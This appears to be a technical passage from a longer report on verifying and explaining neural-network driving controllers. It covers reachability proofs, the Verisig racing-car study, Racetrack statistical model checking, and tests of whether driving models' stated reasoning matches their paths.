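For networks too large to verify, Baluta and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee. Their tool draws random inputs from the region and estimates how many of them violate the property. To know this share to within η/2, with a probability of at most δ of being wrong, it is enough to draw about

12 ln(1/δ) / η²

samples. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that is 55 million, which would take more than 1,000 hours of computing for a large image network. Baluta and colleagues test whether the share is below a chosen threshold instead of estimating it precisely, and report results for large networks within an hour.

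The method does not require access to the network's weights, but it can miss the inputs that an attacker would look for. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, so a region may contain an adversarial example that random sampling would practically never find. Baluta and colleagues found that networks that did well by their measure also tended to resist well-known attacks, so the measure is useful for comparing networks even though it does not rule out an attack.

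Other tools don't rely on chance to measure how much of a region is unsafe. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* describes *ProVe*, which repeatedly halves the input ranges and calculates what percentage of the region violates the property. An engineer can then see whether a failed check involves a tiny part of the region or half of it.

### Following the car through time

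A safe single decision does not make a safe drive, because the network works in a closed loop. Reachability analysis follows all possible drives at once:

1. The program starts with a set of states, such as every position within 10 centimetres of the middle of the lane.
2. It computes a set that contains everything the sensors could report from those states.
3. It bounds the network's outputs for all those sensor readings.
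4. It applies the car's equations of motion to obtain a set that contains every state the car could be in at the next decision.
5. If this set includes no unsafe state, the program repeats the process from there.

The program must also check the movement between decisions, since a car could clip a wall after one decision and be clear of it by the next. If no set contains an unsafe state at any time up to the chosen end time, the proof is complete.

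Each set is usually larger than necessary, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the middle of its lane and the network always corrects half of the offset. After one decision the car is at most 0.5 metres away. But a program that uses plain intervals tracks only that the offset lies between −1 and 1 and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5. It adds the two intervals and gets a possible offset of up to 1.5 metres. After ten decisions the car is within a millimetre of the middle, while the computed set extends about 58 metres to each side.

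Tools limit this growth by using formulas that preserve the connection between offset and correction, and by splitting the starting set into smaller pieces. Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools handled 12 control problems in 2026. In one problem, a car with network-based cruise control follows another at about 30 metres per second, starting 79 to 100 metres behind, when the leading car suddenly slows down. The tool CORA took about three seconds to prove that the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds. The proof covers the next five seconds, in which the network makes 50 decisions. The network has only five layers of 20 neurons each.

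CORA failed on a spacecraft-docking problem. Simulated flights appeared stable, but Sasaki and colleagues report that the computed set "explodes over time", so this analysis does not establish whether the controller is safe. On another problem, balancing a pole on a cart, the proof worked only after the researchers reduced each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its original size, leaving 0.4⁴, or less than 3 per cent, of the original volume of starting states.

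The way a controller is trained can also greatly affect how long it takes to verify. Sasaki and colleagues compared two networks of the same size that steer a robot past an obstacle. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the one with ordinary training and just over 2 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones.

### The racing car in the hallway

A proof about simulated motion is useful only if the real vehicle behaves like the model. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested this with a small racing car that drives along a hallway and turns right at the corner. A network chose the steering angle from lidar distance measurements it received ten times a second. The researchers trained the network in simulation by reinforcement learning, with the throttle fixed and a top speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

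One study tried to prove that a car controlled by a neural network would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds from any starting point in a 20-centimetre range. The verification tool, Verisig, had to divide the range into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 centimetres, and each slice took an average of 1 to 2.5 hours when the network used 21 lidar rays. Verisig spent only about a tenth of this time on the network. It spent most of the time on the lidar model, because a ray near a corner can hit one wall or another and the tool has to analyse each possibility separately.

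Verisig verified seven of the 12 networks with 21 lidar rays. With 41 rays, it nearly finished verifying one network, but two of the 100 slices were still running after 24 hours. It verified none with 61 rays, and the car's lidar produces 1,081.

The researchers then drove the real car with all 12 of the 21-ray networks, ten times each. They first covered most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway, since a reflected ray makes a wall look like open space. The seven verified networks avoided the walls in 64 of 70 runs (91 per cent), and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90 per cent). This comparison does not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour in these conditions. The model was fairly accurate, and nearly all the networks drove well in it, verified or not.

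In the unmodified hallway, two of the seven verified networks hit a wall in most of their ten runs. One completed no runs safely and the other completed two, while the remaining five each completed nine. The training algorithm predicted safety in these runs better than verification did. All six networks trained with TD3 completed nine runs safely, including one that Verisig had failed to verify, while the six trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, completed between zero and eight.

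The proofs concerned a hallway without reflections, so they were not necessarily wrong. When the researchers removed five rays near the corner in their simulation, the simulated car also crashed, in much the same pattern. They could not train a network that coped with the missing rays.

The difficulty of the proofs gave some warning of the crashes. Verisig used 0.5-centimetre slices for the five TD3 networks it verified, but needed 0.2-centimetre slices for the two DDPG networks that later crashed. Needing finer slices suggests that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. The warning was imperfect, since two of the DDPG networks that Verisig could not verify at all drove safely in eight of ten runs.

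### Proofs without a time limit

The racing-car proof covers only seven seconds of driving. Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann published in 2022, can cover runs of any length. It groups states by yes-or-no conditions called predicates. For a car, these could be "the gap is under 20 metres" and "the car is faster than the one ahead". These two predicates divide all possible traffic situations into four groups.

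The program then checks, for each pair of groups, whether the first contains any state in which the network picks an action that leads to the second. If so, it draws an arrow from the first to the second. If no chain of arrows runs from the starting groups to an unsafe group, the policy is safe for as long as it runs. The network's choices rule out some arrows. For example, a car could accelerate towards the vehicle ahead, but if the network never picks that action, the program leaves that possibility out.

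A chain of arrows to an unsafe group does not prove that the policy is unsafe. One arrow may lead only to gaps of 25 metres between two cars, while the next starts from a gap of 90 metres. Adding predicates can put these cases in different groups, but this creates more groups to examine.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* reports that, in tests on adapted planning problems, the method did better than abstraction that ignores the policy and was more widely applicable than checking every state in turn. The 2022 version needed a formal model of the problem, access to the network's weights, and predicates supplied by people.

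Certificates are another way to remove the time limit. A certificate defines a region that is meant to contain no unsafe states and that the controlled system is meant never to leave. If both conditions hold, a system that starts inside the region stays safe indefinitely. The 2026 competition included 12 such certificates, each a neural network with 1,000 to 4,000 weights, for systems with two to six state variables. The best tools conclusively checked all 12 and found six invalid.

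### Cameras

Cameras are the main obstacle to applying these methods to cars. Ivanov and colleagues could calculate each lidar measurement in the hallway from the distance to the wall and the angle of the ray, but no formula gives the pixels of a street scene. A camera records different images of the same road at noon, at dusk and in the rain, and a closed-loop proof would have to cover every image it might record from each position.

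Robustness proofs do not fill this gap, because the changes they cover are far too small. In one competition task, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance a car at 25 mph travels in about a millionth of a second.

Some researchers replace the camera with a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues describe a task of this kind for an aircraft following a taxiway. The generator turns the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two further numbers into an image, which a control network then uses to steer. The verification program handles only four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But the two further numbers have to represent all variation in the surroundings, and the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

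Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, leave out images altogether. They studied an experimental Boeing system in which a network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is heading. The researchers ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers and counted its mistakes. For heading, the results were as follows:

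| True heading | Network's answer: straight | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

They then replaced the camera and the network with this table and a similar one for position. Together with simple rules for steering and movement, the tables form a chain of states with known probabilities, from which a program can compute how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or turn too far.

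An aircraft that starts on the centre line, heading straight, has a 27 per cent chance of turning right at its first decision, mainly because the network often misclassifies "straight" as "left". That turn leaves it to the right of the line and heading right. The chance of another right turn, which would take it past the permitted 35 degrees, is then about 4 per cent, so the probability of exceeding the limit within two decisions is about 1 per cent. This result is for a crude model with three headings and five positions, and is not an estimate of how Boeing's aircraft would behave.

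The network's size does not affect this calculation, and Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds. They also used it to study a run-time check that rejects doubtful images. But the result depends on strong assumptions. The test images must be a representative, independent sample of what the camera will see, and conditions must not change afterwards, which excludes distribution shift. Errors at different steps are also assumed to be independent, although glare that misleads the network in one image will probably mislead it in the next.

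Because the tables come from a limited number of images, the researchers also computed confidence intervals for the final probabilities. This was much slower, and they got no further than four steps within two hours. They had to ignore any kind of mistake that never occurred among the 11,108 images, so the intervals do not cover rare errors absent from the data.

### The worth of a proof about a model

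Ladner and colleagues call formal guarantees essential for certifying safety-critical systems. The argument for them is strongest for rare events, because a proof covers a situation that arises once in a billion miles as thoroughly as one that arises every day. A failed proof can be just as useful, because a counterexample gives engineers a specific input to examine. Baluta and colleagues accept a lower standard, arguing that for many practical purposes, knowing that the chance of failure is small is enough.

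The objection is that every such guarantee holds only for its model. The researchers had measured the racing car and knew the position of every wall in the hallway, but their model left out reflective surfaces, so a verified network failed in all ten runs. The hallway was far simpler than a street, where a model could leave out many more things.

Defenders of the proof can answer that it at least made the assumption explicit, so Ivanov and colleagues could compare the real lidar data with the model, identify the difference and reproduce the crashes in simulation. Evidence from test drives also depends on assumptions, such as that future roads will resemble past ones, and these are harder to list. But explicit assumptions help only if somebody checks them before people ride in the car, and the researchers learned which assumption mattered from crashes in the hallway.

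For current cars, proofs are most promising for small networks that choose a manoeuvre from a short list of measurements, such as the 84 numbers in the motorway study by Cheng and colleagues. Engineers could rerun such a proof after every update. It would show that the network chooses safely if the measurements are correct, but the developer would still need other evidence that the cameras and perception software measure correctly. A purely end-to-end network has no such list of measurements on which to base a proof.

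## What do experiments on a simulated racetrack show?

In Racetrack, a simulated driving problem, the network receives the car's exact position and speed instead of camera images, so researchers can study how well it chooses actions separately from how well it interprets images. The problem is based on a pen-and-paper game that Scientific American described in 1973. Players draw a track on squared paper and try to get a car to the finish in as few moves as possible without hitting a wall. Baier and colleagues propose using Racetrack to study driving networks because researchers know all its rules and can add complications one at a time.

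### Driving as a Markov decision process

In the Racetrack MDP, a state consists of the car's position (x, y) on the grid, its velocity (u, v) in cells per step, and whether it has crashed or reached the goal. The nine actions are accelerations (i, j), where i and j can each be −1, 0 or 1. If an action succeeds, the car changes its velocity and then moves:

u′ = u + i, v′ = v + j, x′ = x + u′, y′ = y + v′.

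The simulation imitates a slippery road by making each action fail with a fixed probability, normally 20 per cent. When an action fails, the car keeps its old velocity. For example, a car at (5, 5) with velocity (2, 0) might choose the action (1, 1). With probability 0.8 its velocity becomes (3, 1) and it moves to (8, 6). With probability 0.2 the action fails and the car moves to (7, 5). The simulation also checks the cells in between, which are (6, 5) and (7, 6) for the move to (8, 6), so a wall at (7, 6) causes a crash even if (8, 6) is free.

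Failed actions are more dangerous at high speed. A car moving at four cells per step can reduce its speed by only one with each action, so it covers at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 more cells before it stops. To stop within six cells, it needs four actions in a row to succeed. The probability of this is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, if a fifth of all actions fail, and 6 per cent if half fail.

Because the model is complete, a computer can also work out the best possible driving. Let V(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s that any policy can achieve. V is 1 at the goal and 0 after a crash, and everywhere else

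V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where P(s′ | s, a) is again the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. If V is 0.9 after a successful action and 0.7 after a failed one, that action is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, and the best policy takes it unless another action is worth more. The program starts with rough values and applies the formula to all states until the values stop changing. This calculation gives researchers something they never have on a real road, a limit that no driver could beat.

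### Training the driver

Researchers in Saarbrücken trained networks with 15 inputs. Four inputs give the car's position and velocity, eight give the distance to the nearest wall in each of eight directions, and three give the distance to the goal. The networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons each and nine outputs, one for each acceleration. Each network has about 5,800 weights and constants, fewer than half as many as one of the ACAS Xu networks for aircraft.

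The training method was deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each output of the neural network estimates the return, or total future reward, expected from one action, and the car takes the action with the highest estimate. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, and a crash lost between 20 and 50. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 1 per cent, so a goal 20 steps away was worth about 82 points and one 60 steps away about 55.

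A crash therefore cost at most half of what the goal was worth, which seems lenient. But with harsher penalties, the car learned to stand still or drive in circles. If one ignores the delay, a drive that reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash earns on average

100p − c(1 − p),

where c is the penalty, while standing still earns nothing. With a penalty of 50, driving is worthwhile once p is above one third. With a penalty of 1,000, p must be above 91 per cent. A network at the start of its training crashes almost every time, so a harsh penalty teaches it to stop moving before it has learned to drive. Penalties below 20 did not work either, because the networks then tended to crash quickly.

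The researchers chose these rewards because they made training effective, not because they reflect how bad a crash is. This is a small example of the specification gap. A high average return does not establish that a network is safe, so its safety needs a separate check.

### Deep statistical model checking

Gros, Hermanns, Hoffmann, Klauck and Steinmetz developed such a check, called deep statistical model checking. As Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies for Sequential Decision Making*, point out, the method treats the network as a black box and does not need its weights. It works as follows:

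1. The program puts the car in a chosen state, usually standing still in one cell.
2. It passes the state to the network, which returns an acceleration.
3. It decides at random whether the action succeeds, and moves the car.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 moves.
5. It repeats the whole drive many times and counts how many drives ended in a crash and how many at the goal.

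The network always picks the same action in the same state, so the only remaining uncertainty is whether actions succeed. This turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a process with probabilities but no choices. Statistical model checking was already an established method for estimating probabilities in such chains. The researchers estimate the probability of reaching the goal separately from that of crashing, because a car that circles forever never crashes but also never reaches the goal.

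A standard inequality, the Okamoto bound, gives the number of drives needed. If q is the true probability of a crash and q′ the share of crashes in n simulated drives, the probability that q′ is off by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of 0.01 at 95 per cent confidence, this must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445.

This formula does not depend on the number of states or the size of the network. It assumes the worst case, so fewer drives are enough if nearly all of them end the same way. By the usual approximation, about 9,600 drives suffice for a crash probability of 0.5, and about 380 for a probability of 0.01. In the Saarbrücken researchers' experiments, networks with very little training almost always crashed and well-trained ones usually reached the goal, so both were quick to check. Half-trained networks took longest.

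The 95 per cent confidence applies to each starting cell separately, so a map of a track with 550 free cells could on average contain as many as 27 estimates that are off by 0.01 or more. To be 95 per cent confident that all 550 estimates are off by less than 0.01, about 50,000 drives per cell are needed.

An error of 0.01 is also far too large for real driving, because it would hide the difference between a policy that crashes once in 200 drives and one that never crashes. Showing that the crash probability is below one in a million would require about 3 million simulated drives without a crash, by the same rule that applies to road miles. At one millisecond per decision and 20 decisions per drive, those drives would take about 17 hours for each starting cell. That is much faster than a road test, and developers could repeat the simulation after every update.

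### Failures that the average return did not reveal

The researchers tested networks on three tracks: Barto-small (12 by 35 cells), Barto-big (30 by 33) and Ring (45 by 50). They drew the results as heat maps, in which each cell's colour shows how likely a car starting there is to crash or reach the goal.

For each track, the researchers first checked the network with the highest average return, the measure that training tries to maximise. On Barto-small, the crash probability was below 0.1 from most cells, though higher in the last bend before the goal. On the other two tracks, it was above 0.5 over large areas. The risk generally grew with the distance to the goal.

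The researchers next tested the network on Barto-big with a more slippery road, where 50 per cent of actions failed, compared with 20 per cent in training. The network matched the best possible policy only near the goal and did much worse elsewhere. Even the best policy did not always reach the goal, so some of the failures were unavoidable. Without the comparison, an engineer could not tell how many failures were due to the network. On a real road, the best possible result is unknown, and developers compare cars with human drivers instead.

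A third experiment examined the effect of further training. The average return on Barto-big was highest after 90,000 training drives, slightly above its level after 70,000, and the car also reached the goal more often overall. But in one area near the start, its chance of reaching the goal had fallen below 25 per cent. An engineer who looked only at the average return would have chosen the later version without noticing this drop.

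On Ring, the researchers compared starting every training drive at the starting line with starting each drive at a random point. With the fixed start, the network happened to find its first successful route through the bottom of the track, then kept to that route and learned nothing useful about the top. With random starts, it learned faster and became more robust. The researchers could easily correct the problem with the fixed start once they saw it on the heat map, but it was not visible in the learning curve, a graph of the average return during training.

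The researchers also checked a simple hand-written policy, which brakes near a wall and otherwise accelerates towards the goal. It was moderately worse than the best networks at reaching the goal, and it took more simulated drives to check because it drove more riskily. At least in this comparison, the best networks were no harder to check statistically than the hand-written policy.

To test the method on larger problems, the researchers divided each cell of Barto-big into up to 25 smaller ones. The finest version had almost 150 million states. The number of drives needed per starting cell hardly changed, but each drive took more steps, so the computing time per starting cell grew roughly in proportion to the size of the map. The total computing time rose steeply because there were also more starting cells to check. The whole study used about 158,000 processing hours, or 18 years of continuous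 computing, though the researchers could split the work among many machines.

This is good evidence that the method can handle a large number of states. But the larger tracks were the same track divided into smaller squares, so the experiment does not show how many more drives a check would need if the simulation included, say, cyclists, roadworks and school buses, each of which can create its own rare situations.

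### Proofs for a program that calls a network

Simulated drives can only give an estimate. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, tried to prove that a car in Racetrack always reaches the goal without crashing. They analysed the network together with the program around it, about 400 lines of C that track the car, call the network and move the car accordingly.

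Existing tools could analyse either the program or the neural network, but not the two together. Analysing only the program means allowing for any acceleration the network might return, and analysing only the network means allowing for any state the car might be in. Christakis and colleagues made one tool of each kind exchange results. The program analysis works out which states the car could be in, and the network analysis works out which accelerations the network could choose in those states. The program analysis then uses those accelerations to work out where the car could be next.

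The form in which the tools exchange results can affect whether a proof succeeds. Suppose the actions are numbered and the network could choose only action 1 or action 7. If the program analysis can store only a range, it has to record "1 to 7", which includes five actions the network would never choose. If one of them could lead into a wall, the proof fails. Christakis and colleagues therefore used a representation that can store separate alternatives.

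The researchers tried to prove that the car reaches the goal within 50 steps, whichever of its actions fail. Each action may succeed or fail, so there could be up to 2⁵⁰ different drives from a single cell (about a million billion), too many to check one by one. The combined analysis succeeded for 216 starting cells on Barto-small, 455 on Barto-big and 499 on Ring, or roughly 93, 83 and 73 per cent of the free cells. Analysing the program without the network did not succeed for any cell. Each starting cell took between 12 and 19 minutes on average, with most of that time spent on the program rather than the network.

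These proofs make the generous assumption that actions never fail within three cells of a wall. When Christakis and colleagues reduced this margin to two cells and then to one, they could prove fewer starting cells safe. They did not remove the margin because no starting cell would then have been provably safe. If every action can fail, a moving car may continue straight until it hits something. The probability of ten failures in a row is only one in ten million, but a safety proof must cover every possible drive, however unlikely. For a car exposed to chance events such as ice or another driver's mistake, an estimate of the risk may therefore be more informative than a failed proof.

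The analysis generally succeeded for fewer cells with moderately and poorly trained networks than with well-trained ones. The one exception was on Barto-big, where it could rule out a crash from more cells for the poorly trained network than for the moderately trained one, but could not prove that the car reaches the goal. Christakis and colleagues suspect that poorly trained networks may at first learn only to avoid crashes, because the training penalised crashing more than getting stuck.

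They also added a safeguard to the program. Before each move, the safeguard simulated the network's next three decisions and reversed the acceleration if they led to a crash. With a moderately trained network on Barto-small, this allowed proofs for some cells where they had previously failed. But it made the program more complicated to analyse, and the average time per cell rose from 28 to 107 minutes.

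*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) avoids the 50-step limit and the grid on a simpler task, cruise control. Its safety proofs hold for an unlimited time and cover the car's continuous movement. The networks had two or four layers of 64 neurons, and the analysis took between 47 and 300 seconds. For the larger network, it found situations that led to a collision. After the researchers retrained that network, the analysis proved it safe except in one region, where an emergency brake could take over. The researchers need to analyse the car's motion only once and can reuse the result whenever they retrain the network. This reuse addresses one of the main weaknesses of proofs about learned drivers, but only for a car that follows another in a straight line.

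### Finding the cause and repairing it

A heat map shows where a policy fails, but not what the car does there. To show this, researchers from Dresden and Saarbrücken built TraceVis, which draws the simulated drives as tubes above the track. It can use height to represent time, and it groups drives that end in the same crash or at the same point of the goal. Baier and colleagues report that engineers can use it to tell whether a bad decision or an unlucky slip mainly caused a crash.

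TraceVis makes the network's behaviour easier to understand, which is one form of perspicuity, but it doesn't explain why the network selects one acceleration over another. A person can take in hundreds of drives at once because a Racetrack car moves on a flat map. Drawing the behaviour of a car that reacts to 20 other road users would be much harder.

Engineers can use the results of a check to improve training, for instance by starting more training drives in the areas where the car fails. According to Mazouni and colleagues, researchers have already used deep statistical model checking to improve learned policies in this way. The method is also part of MoGym, a toolset for training a policy and checking it against the same formal model. This makes it practical for engineers to repeat the check throughout training, instead of only at the end, and notice damage like that on Barto-big.

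Large problems have too many starting states to check them all, so researchers also search directly for failures. One way is fuzzing, a software testing method that generates many variations of an input and looks for those that make a program fail. When researchers apply it to a driving policy, they must distinguish avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. For example, a car that enters a narrow dead end at four cells per step needs six free cells to stop. With only five, it will crash whatever the network does, so researchers learn nothing about the policy from the test. The network is at fault if the car crashes with ten free cells and no slips.

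Baier and colleagues described an early version of this method for a simulated motorway, where the car changes lanes to overtake slower traffic. It searches for traffic situations that are safe until the network's decisions make them dangerous. The search can give engineers specific mistakes to correct, but it cannot measure how common such mistakes are, because it deliberately looks for bad cases. Finding no mistakes also does not prove that the network makes none.

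### How far the laboratory is from the road

Racetrack is much simpler than real driving, as the researchers who use it acknowledge. Baier and colleagues call it a "toy example", and *Research on Perspicuous Automated Decisions*, a web page by the Center for Perspicuous Computing (CPEC), describes it as "arguably very far away from the true challenges of automated driving". The basic version has no traffic, speed limits or sensors, so the crash probabilities don't indicate how often real cars crash.

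The experiments show that average performance can rise while performance in some places gets worse, and that the choice of starting points can leave part of the world unlearned, even when the world is tiny and never changes. Developers of real cars therefore cannot assume that an improving average rules out such problems. However, the networks were small and their training was simple, and a larger network with more varied training might avoid many of the failures. The experiments give developers a reason to look for local failures, but they cannot be used to estimate how many there will be.

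Baier and colleagues do not intend to stop at the toy. In 2020 they listed seven simplifications and proposed to remove them one by one. CPEC's *Racetrack*, an undated summary that looks ahead to the project's second funding period, describes later extensions, including versions with aircraft and drones. Together with the experiments on finer grids, they give the following picture:

| Simplification | Status in 2020 | Later status |
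|---|---|---|
| No fuel or other resources | work under way on fuel tanks and engine types | resource use included |
| Constant road and weather | work under way on tarmac, sand and ice | random events included |
| No traffic | work under way on lane changes | traffic included |
| Coarse grid | planned | up to 25 times as many cells |
| Movement in discrete steps | planned | continuous movement included |
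| View of the whole track from above | limited view planned for the lane-change version | not mentioned in the summary |
| Complete information | planned | not mentioned in the summary |

The researchers have thus made the most progress in making the simulated world richer. They appear to have made less progress in limiting what the car knows about that world, which matters more for a real car because its sensors can miss a pedestrian behind a van. The extensions in the table exist separately, and the table does not show that anyone has combined them all in one model and checked a network in it.

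Another objection is that the model may be wrong. Mazouni and colleagues note that deep statistical model checking needs a formal model of the problem that a computer can run. In Racetrack, the researchers set the probability that an action fails, so they know it exactly, but nobody knows exactly how likely a cyclist is to swerve at a certain junction. The 95 per cent confidence covers only chance variation between simulated drives, not wrong assumptions in the model. If a model had allowed pedestrians to cross only at crosswalks, for instance, no number of simulated drives would have revealed the fault behind the crash in Tempe.

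Developers with detailed simulators can vary the assumptions they know are uncertain, as the researchers did when they raised the failure rate from 20 to 50 per cent, but this does not help with events that nobody thought to include. Comparing a network with the best possible policy is harder still, because calculating that policy requires the probabilities for every state, and a simulator detailed enough for real traffic has far too many states.

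The lack of a camera limits this method less than it limits proofs, because the method treats the network as a black box that receives an input and returns an action. In principle, the simulation could draw a picture of each state and give it to the network, much as the image generator does in the taxiway proofs. The Saarbrücken researchers leave this to future work, and the check would likewise cover only the kinds of picture that the program can draw. For now, the method, like proofs, best suits networks that choose a manoeuvre from a finished description of the traffic.

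## Can people understand a learned driver well enough to supervise it?

A simulation can show engineers where a network fails, but not why it produced the action that led to the failure. Engineers need to know why to correct the network. Supervising drivers and remote assistants need to understand the network at least well enough to notice when something is going wrong.

### Who needs to understand what

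An explanation must serve a different purpose at each of the three moments that the Saarbrücken and Dresden researchers distinguish. At design time, engineers have weeks and can rerun a situation a thousand times with small changes. They want to know which feature of the scene led to an action so that they can change the training. At run time, a driver or remote assistant may have only seconds, and mainly needs to know what the car is about to do and whether to intervene. At inspection time, after a crash, investigators have months but only the data the car recorded. They need the actual cause, because a wrong one would lead the developer to repair the wrong thing.

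The researchers also distinguish explications from explanations. According to the DFG's project summary, explications are structures, particularly mathematical ones, that formal design and analysis methods produce. Other methods, such as visualisation and language processing, then turn them into explanations that people can understand.

Suppose a verification program finds that a motorway network like those of Cheng and colleagues can break its rule about moving left. The program outputs 84 numbers describing one traffic situation. This explication is exact and a computer can check it, but hardly anyone could picture the traffic from it. An explanation would be a sentence such as "The network moves left when a lorry is alongside and the lane ahead is empty." This is much easier to understand, but it is a stronger claim, because it covers many situations and the program found only one.

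### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the process behind the decision. An explanation that merely sounds right is plausible. If a car stops at a red light behind another car, "stopping for the red light" is a plausible explanation, but the network may have reacted only to the car in front. Nobody would notice the difference until the car approached a red light with no car in front of it.

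Making explanations more plausible does not necessarily make them more faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found, in experiments outside driving, that training improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness. A faithful explanation can also reveal a flaw in the network. If a car brakes for shadows, a faithful explanation points to the shadow, which an engineer needs to know.

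### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of a camera image according to how much it affected the network's output. Suppose a car brakes behind a cyclist, and an engineer wants to know whether the network reacted to her or to the van parked beside her. A simple way to make the map is to compute the gradient, which measures how much the braking output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If the strongest colours lie on the cyclist, the network probably reacted to her.

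The gradient can miss a cause completely. Let a be 1 if there are brake lights ahead and b be 1 if there is a red traffic light, and let the braking output be

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

If a and b are both present, the output is 1. A small reduction in either one doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero and the heat map is blank, even though the car would not brake if both disappeared.

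Researchers test a heat map by changing the input. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes such a test for text, and it works the same way for images. A program masks the parts the map rates most important, one after another, and records how soon the output changes. It then starts again with the least important parts. If the map is faithful, the output changes early in the first run and late in the second.

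*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a related measure called infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that the map predicts and the actual change. In the braking example, one can remove the brake lights, the red light or both. The blank map predicts no change in any of the three cases and is wrong only about the last, where the output falls by 1, so its infidelity is 1/3. A map that gives each light a score of 0.5 is right about the last case and wrong by 0.5 in the other two, so its infidelity is 1/6. No pair of scores brings the infidelity to zero, because one score per light cannot express that either light is enough on its own.

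The result also depends on how the program removes objects from the image. If it replaces a cyclist with a grey rectangle, the network may brake for the rectangle, because that is also a strange object on the road. Even a faithful map shows only where the important pixels are, not whether the network braked because the cyclist was close or because her jacket was red.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different action, such as "had the cyclist been one metre further left, the car would not have braked". In a simulator, engineers can move the cyclist in small steps, rerunning the network after each step until its action changes. This also tests the explanation, because the network processes the altered scene.

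Testing how a driving model reacts to a changed scene in a recorded drive requires a program to edit the images, and the edit can go wrong. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed vehicles and other objects from real footage to see how driving models would react. Five people rated the results of three editing programs. The best program scored 4.61 out of 5, probably because it also removed shadows and reflections. The researchers still had to discard some scenes, for instance when a car was gone but the red glare of its tail lights remained.

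*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactuals to define which objects matter. An object is "active" if the car would be moving differently had the object been absent for the previous two seconds. It is "dormant" if it has no effect now but could have one after a single movement within half a second, like a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk. Anything else, such as a car parked well out of the way, is a "distractor". These categories are hard to apply even with plenty of time. A large language model drafted the causal descriptions of 3,189 scenes, and human reviewers had to correct 46 per cent of them.

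### Surrogates and probes

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the network. For example, engineers record the network's decisions in many situations and train a small decision tree on them. The tree might contain the rule "brake if the gap is under two seconds and shrinking", which anyone can read. To test the tree, engineers count how often it chooses the same action as the network in new situations.

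A high count of matching decisions can be misleading, like the 99 per cent accuracy in Frozen Lake. If a network brakes hard in 1 per cent of its decisions, a tree that never brakes hard can agree with it 99 per cent of the time and still leave out the behaviour that matters most. Engineers therefore have to measure agreement separately for rare and dangerous situations. A tree large enough to agree everywhere may be as hard to read as the braking table with 312.5 million rows.

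Probes, such as those Jeon and colleagues used to find predictions about other vehicles, examine the network's internal activity. The information a probe finds may play no part in the decision, so researchers can test it by changing it inside the network, as they did, and seeing whether the action changes. This gets closer to the mechanism than the other methods do, but an outside investigator may not have the access it requires.

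### Reasons in words

Some vision-language-action models generate text about the scene before they output a path. For example, Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, might generate a sentence saying that the car should slow down because the light ahead is red, and then output a path for the next 6.4 seconds. Passengers and investigators could read such sentences without training.

However, the path may not depend on the sentence. According to *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, some of them compute both from the same visual features, so the text is more like a commentary than a plan. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the path agrees with the text, or by editing the text and seeing whether the path changes.

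Manalu and colleagues did both. To measure agreement, they took the cases in which a model's text announced a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. To measure dependence, they replaced the text, for example changing "left" to "right", and had the model compute the path again from the same images. Any change of wording can shift the path a little, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. They then compared the remainder with the effect of blanking the cameras. On the same collection of real footage, three models gave these results:

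| Model | Path ended on the announced side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | under 1% |

The effects are percentages of the change caused by blanking the cameras. AutoVLA's text predicted the direction well, but deleting the text changed the path more than altering the decision in it did. The images probably determined both the text and the path. In the two Alpamayo models, the decision in the text had more influence, but the text predicted the direction no better than chance.

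The Alpamayo figures may be too pessimistic. On a road that curves to the right, a car can move slightly left within its lane and still end up further to the right. A measure based only on where the path ends would count this as a contradiction.

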